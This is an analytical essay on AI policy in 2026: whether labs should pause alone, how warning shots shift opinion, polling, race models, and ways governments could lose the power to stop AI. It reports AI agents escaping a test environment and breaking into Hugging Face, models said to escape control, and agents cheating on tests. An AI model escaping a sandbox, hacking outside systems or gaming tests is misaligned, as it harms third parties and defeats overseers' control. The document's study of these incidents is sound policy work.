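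The threshold may also have caused less of the slowdown than the dates suggest. *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to an earlier incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The pause is therefore partly evidence of how OpenAI reacts to an actual failure, rather than of whether it keeps a promise made in advance.

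In its statements from August 7 to September 1, OpenAI never cites competitors as a reason to relax its safeguards. The company slowed part of its work without an agreement, accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research, and still released its most capable model yet. This is good evidence that a leading company can slow down alone for a few weeks. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, because rivals could overtake the company.

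### Stopping without an agreement

Geoffrey Irving, who did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks companies should not wait for an agreement. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he says it is not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab now. He says the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. He adds that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. The stag hunt example supports this, since it became a prisoner's dilemma when the risks were a tenth as large.

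Irving would prefer an industry agreement, federal law or an international treaty, but he fears these could take years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow AI development. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he complains that the heads of the labs "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

In the two-country example, a developer concerned only with extinction should hold back if there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. That threshold is harder to reach with several rivals. If each of four companies has an independent 60% chance of following, the chance that all four do is only 13%. Irving argues that their decisions are not independent, because each company that stops puts pressure on the rest. That is plausible among American companies whose leaders already say they want to slow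 down, but less so for a company or government that does not believe in the danger. Mowshowitz did not yet agree that stopping alone was rational, though he was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asks employees to act without waiting for their companies. He rejects both the claim that the United States has to beat China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build the technology safely.

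If Bengio is right, the careful leader's safety advantage may be very small. In Carlsmith's example, winning improves safety only because the careful developer carries a 50% risk and its rival a 60% risk. If both carried a 60% risk, winning would affect only who led the world if humanity survived. Bengio also says that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. That principle can't guide a choice between options that all carry some risk, but his objection to the race doesn't depend on it.

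Some former Anthropic employees make similar criticisms. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models there and resigned in September 2026, said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves (Financial Express, *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, 2026). He argued that rushing to solve alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. The 80% to 89% confidence required in Carlsmith's example fits that standard, and few people could justify being that confident about what their rivals would do if they stopped.

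Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low. But he also said that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not on track to do so. Anthropic may still be safer than its rivals, but his reply does not show that the difference is large enough to justify racing. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) suggests that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

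An employee's decision to leave differs from a company's decision to stop because its effect depends on the employee's work. If a capabilities researcher leaves, the company may slow down a little, but if a safety researcher leaves, it may continue at the same speed with less care. Irving's statement concerns capabilities research, while Bengio is appealing to people who prioritize safety, and the case for leaving is harder to make for them. Bengio accepts that employees have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He could hire some of those who leave, since LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to try to build safer AI, needs staff. Benton joined METR, where he can evaluate companies' systems from outside, and Reed reports that Irving wants more safety researchers to work for governments.

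The calculations also leave out a moral reason to stop. Carlsmith notes that a developer might refuse to be the one who destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do it anyway. On that view, a rival's recklessness does not make one's own risk acceptable.

The companies now agree with their critics that AI development may need to slow down, but they disagree about who should go first. Sam Altman told reporters that pacing AI is in everyone's interest, and Axios reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, says that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone. If the companies believe this, each could publicly promise to stop when named rivals also stop, and say what evidence it would accept that they had. A company would lose little by promising this if its rivals continued,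 and the promise would make it safer for another company to go first.

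## Does evidence of danger build support for restraint?

AI companies would find it easier to slow down together if they, their governments and voters all believed the danger was real. Some people therefore argue that one benefit of continuing to develop AI is that a visible failure can make limits politically possible when predictions cannot. In their view, tolerating some danger from today's systems may prevent a worse disaster with later ones. A warning shot is a failure or near miss that falls short of existential catastrophe but shows the danger to people who had doubted it.

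Game theory gives the argument some support. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Suppose, in the simplified version of their model, that a state thinks losing control of AI is twice as bad as winning is good, and that its evenly matched rival is pausing. The state does better to race if it puts the chance of losing control at 15%, but better to pause if it puts the chance at 17%. A government whose estimate is close to the threshold might reverse its policy after one alarming incident.

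But a warning shot justifies present risk only to the extent that it makes limits more likely than safer evidence would. In an invented example, strict limits would halve a later risk of 30%, and there is a 20% chance that governments will impose them, so the expected later risk is 27%. If a warning shot doubled the chance of limits to 40%, the later risk would fall to 24%, which would justify a present risk of just under 4%. If laboratory findings alone would have raised the chance of limits to 35%, the warning shot would justify a present risk of only about 1%.

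The events of 2026 give some idea of how people inside AI companies, governments and the public each respond to evidence of danger.

### People inside AI companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face. Axios reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. His reaction suggests that a real failure can affect even people who, like him, have heard the arguments about AI risk for years.

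A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

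The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* also names Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous, in a saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. By August 2, there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

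Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, and Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. He attributes its broad support partly to its modest request, which people could accept without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

The signatories disagreed about both. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, but stressed that this was very approximate. Dean Ball, another signatory, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people in the industry want a workable way to slow AI development, but it doesn't show how many would use it soon or how much they would slow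 down.

The July break-in's contribution is also hard to judge. The letter doesn't mention it. The letter's stated concern is that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Anthropic had given much the same reason in June when it called for a way to pause, and had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta who signed the letter, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. The break-in may still have persuaded more people to sign. David Krueger, an AI researcher outside the companies, told Nolan he thought many people felt a general unease that had several causes.

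John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He said the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt, this can matter as much as new evidence of danger. People who were already worried learn that their counterparts at rival companies are worried too, without anyone first being harmed.

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. He reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting such models on safety grounds. OpenAI also supported *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows that a company can favor having the means to slow down while opposing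 a particular limit.

Senator Sanders went further than the employees in his August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He wrote that their scientists had asked for a "pause button", and he demanded that the companies pause AI development now. As evidence, he cited the July break-in, reports from Anthropic and Meta that their own models had escaped control, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. The viruses had hurt nobody, but Sanders feared that the same methods could lead to biological weapons. He quoted Anthropic's old promise to pause and similar promises from OpenAI and Meta, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. The companies did not stop, and OpenAI released Astra within weeks.

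Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought the dispute to a larger audience. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). His resignation showed that someone with inside knowledge took the danger seriously enough to give up a career in the industry, though it gave the public no new technical evidence.

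On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that his two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the July break-in. He feared that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

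Their agreement committed them to much less than a slowdown. Amodei and Altman each promised to give outside evaluators the same access to their company's systems as employees have. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics have sometimes dismissed such warnings as marketing. Delaying or canceling a product is better evidence that a company means what it says, because it costs the company money. On September 28, OpenAI canceled the release of Astra 6.1 after internal tests showed the model did not meet its safety standards, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026).

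### What governments did

The US government had begun to restrict AI models before the July break-in. Axios traces the government's new role to April, when Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking abilities. Nolan reports that Anthropic later suspended two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

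These restrictions were compulsory, and officials imposed them because of what the models could do. They were also temporary and improvised. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency. A 2026 press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, calls using an export law for this purpose awkward.

That press release announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm.

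The two congressmen cited the break-in as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. But the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure, so the break-in can't have been their reason for drafting it. It did give them a vivid example and perhaps a good moment to introduce the bill. The House lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, a step that does not bind anyone.

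The same caution applies to the government's new voluntary system for reviewing models before release, which began in early August. President Trump signed the executive order behind it on June 2, and Financial Express reports that the order set a deadline of August 1. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the rules secret from everyone except a select group of companies. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government made them stricter after July.

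In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated September 3, the lead sponsors of three state laws used the term "warning shot" for recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. The sponsors had already written laws against such dangers, so they were not the doubters a warning shot is supposed to convince. State laws do bind companies, but those in New York and California do not limit the speed of development. They mainly require safety frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

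On September 29, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and announced the White House Accord. The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to prevent those systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Jeong (2026), a Korean report on the meeting, lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

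The agreement responds to the kind of failure that happened in July, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said it would not be legally enforceable. The text allows for its steps to become law later. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development and said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The employees' letter had asked for the means to slow AI development internationally, but Trump offered audits by companies that had agreed to police themselves.

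International talks had also begun before OpenAI's disclosure. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), G7 leaders had met AI executives in France, and the United Nations had opened its first global dialogue on governing AI in Geneva on July 6.

In the ten weeks between the disclosure and the accord, alarm led to statements, a bill and voluntary promises, but no binding federal limit on the pace of AI development. The firmest federal restrictions of the year had come earlier and followed from findings about what models could do. Ten weeks is a short time for legislation, so the break-in may still have a lasting effect. But a serious incident, public concern and requests from the industry's own leaders were not enough to produce quick restraint from a president who opposed it.

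Expert warnings can also prompt governments to act without an accident. Roussel and colleagues describe expert warnings about AI in 2023 that preceded an American executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. That November, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. These steps were mostly about gathering information.

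### What the public already thought

Most Americans already supported controlling AI before the July break-in, so the break-in cannot have created that support. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60% backed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, citing the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call. They also cite two polls from 2023. In a YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity.

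Two detailed surveys preceded the break-in in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) used a nationally representative sample and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used online panels that people choose to join and had a margin of 4.2 points. After the break-in, The Standard reported results from a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac poll, and AP-NORC published its own poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The table paraphrases one question from each survey.

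| Poll | Date in 2026 | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17 to March 20 | 1,330 adult US citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
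| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Standard | September 17–20 | People across the US | Would it be good to slow AI development? | 55% yes |
| Quinnipiac | September | Americans | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published October 8 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

None of these polls repeats another's question, so they can't show how opinion changed. The gap between the 43% who worried about extinction in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't establish that fear rose sharply. Nor can a drop in support for restraint be inferred from the 60% who supported a pause in 2023 and the 55% who favored slowing AI in September 2026. Even if these trends were real, the break-in would be only one of many possible causes.

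In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. The ban won 63% against no regulation but only 21% against mandatory safety standards. The same people answered both questions over the same two days. The institute interprets the 63% as mainly rejecting an unregulated industry.

Support for strict control looked much stronger when the institute asked people whether they agreed with a single statement. 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements when they don't hear the other side, so the forced choices are a better guide to what voters would accept if it meant giving something up.

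Politicians can also overinterpret such answers. Lieu's office cited the 86% as support for the exact kind of shutdown capability in the AI Kill Switch Act. The survey did not specify how an off switch would work, and that question did not cover whether a cabinet secretary should be able to use one.

The simplest way to measure the effect of the break-in would be to repeat the June questions. With samples of the same size, the AI Policy Institute could reliably detect a change of about six points where opinion is evenly divided. The question about standards or a ban would be more informative than the one about an off switch, because support for an off switch was already so high that it could hardly rise.

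Even if voters' answers had not changed, they might have come to care more about the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Politicians can safely ignore a majority that doesn't base its votes on the issue. A warning shot might therefore work by making people care more about a view they already hold, which most of the questions in the table would not measure.

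### Real incidents and predictions

Focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in summer 2026 offer more direct evidence about persuasion. Conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script on AI risk (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script supported its claims about future catastrophe with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

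For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of the July break-in. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect. People who heard the new script no longer treated catastrophic risk as implausible, and many were horrified. Most had never heard of the break-in, although it had dominated discussion inside the industry for weeks. A visible failure may therefore not persuade the public unless somebody tells them about it.

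These results are suggestive, but they come from focus groups, which are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It also names no sponsor, and the research was meant to find messages that would win support for regulation. Besides describing the break-in, the second script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of saying that it makes people dumber. No group heard only the account of the break-in, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that account.

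In the first round, people also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These included federal testing, incident reports, a kill switch and tighter controls on chip exports. The break-in made catastrophe more believable, but support for these policies did not depend on that belief. None of the six would pause development or limit its pace, and belief in catastrophe might matter much more to support for those measures.

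Trippenbach and colleagues had argued a year earlier that talk of extinction is a poor way to mobilize people. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

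This method measures which messages people prefer, so even the most preferred message might persuade very few people to act. The study also compared topics and did not test an account of a real loss of control. Its results are therefore more consistent with the Engagious results than they first appear. A real break-in makes an abstract danger concrete, though it is still further from most people's lives than losing a job.

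A campaign built on jobs or children may also win policies that do little to reduce existential risk. People worried about jobs might demand retraining or protection from dismissal, and parents might demand age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such concerns will make AI a more important political issue and create demand for broader safeguards. But people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs and rarely connected the risk to politics, often seeing retraining as their own responsibility.

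Those everyday concerns could also explain much of the political pressure in 2026. In the Annenberg survey, which came months before the break-in, 49% opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them, while 41% of employed respondents were worried about losing work to AI. By September, data centers were an issue in midterm races in both parties, mainly because of electricity prices and land and water use. At the White House meeting on AI safety, Trump spent part of his time with reporters promising that technology companies would make large contributions to the communities around their data centers.

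A government can satisfy voters on these issues without making AI safer. Cheaper electricity and payments to local communities would ease opposition to data centers, and companies might then expand faster. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. Some of the opposition may therefore be a demand for better terms, which politicians could misread as support for slowing AI down.

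### Support that needs no harm

Several of the year's most important steps toward restraint followed from research findings alone.

| Step in 2026 | Main evidence behind it | Did it follow from harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public | The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws | No |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls | Their hacking abilities | No |
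| Anthropic calls for a way to pause | AI's growing share of the work of building AI | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training | The July break-in | Yes |
| Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | The approach of automated AI research | Perhaps in part |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace | AI's ability to improve itself, and the break-in | In part |
| OpenAI cancels the release of Astra 6.1 | Internal safety tests | No |

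The table may understate the effect of harm. OpenAI canceled Astra 6.1 because of its own tests, but it did so two months after the break-in, when its leaders had strong reasons to take a bad result seriously. A real failure can make people act on later findings that they might otherwise have explained away.

Experts and officials seem easier than the public to convince of a danger before it causes harm. They can read a technical report, and in April a demonstration of what Mythos could do was enough to change American policy. Most people lack the time and training to judge that kind of evidence, and the conservatives in the Engagious groups had little faith in warnings from the people who sell the technology. Harm to someone outside the company is harder to dismiss as marketing than a warning from the company itself.

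That difference still gives a developer little reason to accept more existential risk. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and in a properly sealed environment OpenAI might have recorded the same attempt without the agents reaching another company. It could then have published the attempt as a research finding and let outside experts confirm it. A survey could help show whether the public would have believed it. Researchers could randomly give people a warning from an expert, a confirmed laboratory result or an account of the real break-in, then ask them to choose between safety standards and a pause. If the laboratory result persuaded people almost as well as the break-in, very little present risk would be worth accepting to persuade the public.

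## Can the chance to stop be lost while evidence accumulates?

Evidence of danger lowers later risk only if people can still act on it. In the earlier example of a warning shot, strict limits would halve a later risk of 30%, and the shot raised the chance of such limits from 20% to 40%. But AI keeps improving and spreading while people wait for the evidence. If limits would certainly have worked at the start but have only a 50% chance of working after the wait, then a 20% chance of limits at the start and a 40% chance after the wait both leave an expected later risk of 27%, and accepting the present risk has not reduced the later one.

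### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments that could make it very hard or impossible for governments to restrain AI later. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. He starts from a plan for stopping, under which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor, and restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade. The plan relies on training needing a lot of hardware. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it.

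| What governments could lose | How it could happen | How hard it would be to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, closed military sites, new chip factories | Mostly difficult |
| A training limit that works | Better algorithms, new AI methods, training across many small sites | Difficult to almost impossible |
| A world without dangerous models | A developer trains one, someone releases or steals it, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
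| Political support | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, conflict between the US and China | Difficult for dependence and conflict, easier for the rest |

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips would be enough after about six years at the slow rate, or less than two at the fast rate. Progress would probably slow under a ban, since research on algorithms also uses a lot of computing power, but regulators would still have to keep lowering the limit and watching smaller clusters.

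A dangerous model is much harder to stop once somebody has trained it. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor everyone with enough chips to run the model. This is a serious problem for the late pause that Bostrom favors, because it would begin just after governments had lost their easiest chance to stop the system. A late pause could still work if one well-guarded developer held the only copies, but other countries would have to take the developer's word for that.

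Several of these changes are already visible. Smugglers and legitimate sellers are spreading chips to more countries, both leading companies and smaller groups are publishing methods for training a model across separate sites, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Other conditions still favor control. A fairly small number of large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

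The economic and political routes are slower. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, what they would lose by stopping becomes easier to see than the danger of continuing. Investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may also grow attached to AI companions, or value AI for medical advances it has made or that companies promise it will make. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against limits and to use AI for persuasion. He cites one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

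Public attachment to AI is still mostly a prediction, since the 2026 polls found that most Americans wanted slower development. Job losses and misuse could sustain that view. Barnett's plan would also let people keep using existing systems, so dependence on today's AI would not by itself prevent a ban on training stronger models. Dependence would be a much greater obstacle if the systems people relied on were already dangerous.

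*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes a ban on further AI research as one way humanity might survive, and advises people to use accidents to win one. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred responded that job losses from rapid automation were a plausible warning shot, so faster automation might make a ban more likely. In their December 2025 replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt this. They know of no good historical case in which labor unrest led to a permanent ban on automating a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. They also argue that unrest in the United States would do little to change Chinese policy, and that AI becomes harder to remove the more widely an economy uses it.

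Stronger evidence mainly helps to build political support, and Barnett thinks governments could reverse several of the political obstacles. Evidence helps much less with the technical obstacles, most of which would be difficult or almost impossible to undo. He also warns that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before a developer trains it. This uncertainty is a good reason to make cheap preparations now, but a weaker reason for an immediate ban, because it does not show that the deadline is close.

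### Why a greater danger may not slow a race

Governments might keep the power to stop and still decline to use it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of a safe AGI to the country that deploys it first, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that each country suffers in a disaster. If the loser of the race gets none of the benefit, the two outcomes for a country are worth:

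- πV − (1 − π)D − I if it deploys first;
- −(1 − π)D if its rival deploys first.

The gain from going first is the difference between them, πV − I. The cost of disaster cancels out because both countries suffer it whichever one deploys. In an invented example, V is 100, I is 10 and π is 80%.

| Cost of disaster to each country | Value of going first | Value of letting the rival go first | Gain from going first |
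|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Both countries would rather that nobody deployed, yet each prefers deploying to letting the other do it. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with the loss a disaster would cause. In the example, it covers every V between 12.5 and about 260 when the loss is 1,000, and extends to about 2,500 when the loss is 10,000. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

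A warning shot that only made disaster look worse would not change the choice in the table, but it could speed up the race if each country thought its own system was safer. Suppose each puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Each would then think that going first prevents some of the danger, so the gain from going first rises to 170 if a disaster is a loss of 1,000, and to 1,070 if it is a loss of 10,000. The leaders most worried about disaster would have the strongest reason to hurry. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a forum post, similarly places both the best and some of the worst outcomes in worlds where the US government is very alert to AI.

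These results depend on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys, with the same chance of disaster. The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither does. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q if the first country holds back, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both countries get zero. The gain from going first is now

πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

The cost of disaster matters again unless q is exactly one. In the example, holding back is better if q is below 65% when a disaster costs 1,000, and below 96.5% when it costs 10,000. A worse disaster therefore makes restraint easier, as in the stag hunt, except between countries that are almost sure of each other's recklessness. In a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan says that study describes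 the choice before a race begins, while his model describes a race already under way.

A real warning shot would change more than the estimated harm from a disaster. It might lower each country's confidence in its own system, which reduces the gain from going first, and convince each that the other is frightened enough to wait. Tan's result is a good reason not to rely on alarm alone, but it does not show that alarm is useless.

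Tan thinks voluntary pauses will fail unless the rewards change, and he suggests two ways to change them. A developer could post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. For the developer to choose as a planner who cared about both countries would, the sum would have to be twice the loss each country would suffer in a disaster, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. A much smaller sum could still help. In the example, a penalty of 70 for any uncertified launch would remove the gain from going first. If the developer paid only when its system failed, the penalty would have to be 350.

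The other way is to share the benefits. In the example, going first would bring no gain if the losing country received about 44% of V. Verification can also help while a rival is clearly far from having AGI, because the leader then has time to wait. Near the end it could have the opposite effect, since a country that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with shared benefits. All of this requires someone to enforce the promises, which is much harder between countries than between companies.

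### A long run without disaster

People may also lose the will to stop because nothing terrible happens. Suppose someone starts with three views of AI and then sees a series of releases without a disaster. The figures are invented.

| View | At the start | After 20 quiet releases | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe at every level | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Every release has a 5% chance of disaster | 25% | 11% | 0.2% |
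| Disaster is possible only with stronger systems | 25% | 30% | 33% |

The quiet releases are good evidence against a steady danger, so this person should become more confident that AI is safe. But a technology that becomes dangerous only later would have produced the same record as a safe one. As the steady danger becomes less likely, the probability of the later danger rises from 25% to 33%, and no number of quiet releases of weaker systems would lower it again.

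The record would be more useful if it included near misses as well as disasters, such as attempts to escape that safeguards stopped. If a developer looked just as hard for near misses as its systems grew stronger and found fewer of them, it would have some evidence that its methods were keeping up with those systems.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers whether governments should lift a limit on AI after a period without incidents. He calls such a period weak evidence at best, because it would mostly show that the systems allowed under the limit were safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

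Tests can also give people false reassurance. Finke describes one in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and nobody managed to get harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the organizers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

False reassurance is especially harmful when people are becoming more dependent on AI. The releases that make people dismiss the danger also lead businesses to reorganize around AI. By the time a stronger system showed that the danger was real, stopping would be more expensive and fewer people would have prepared for it.

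### Could safety work make the eventual failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, take the worry about false reassurance much further. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it could turn some broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument against AI safety work has the same four premises:

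- AI will eventually have a serious failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion most people will reject. They defend the first premise by pointing out that every safeguard depends on fallible people and institutions. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, which destruction does not. AI could strengthen defenses as fast as it strengthens threats, but even a brief lead for the threats might be disastrous.

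But imperfect safety does not make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10% for the first generation of AI and halves with each new one, the total chance is only about 19%, however many generations follow. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that human error sets a minimum risk for each generation. If that minimum is 1%, failure does become certain in the long run, unless people stop building new generations. That is a reason to limit how powerful AI becomes, but a poor reason to abandon safety work. A reader of an online post about Cappelen and colleagues' paper objected similarly that the main safety measure many people propose is to pause, which the comparison with the climber does not fit.

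A more basic problem is that the argument ranks choices by the first failure alone. In the paper's counterexample, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is plainly right, even though it makes the first attack worse because the town is now hit first. Likewise, an early AI failure makes the world safer only if people respond by stopping or becoming more careful.

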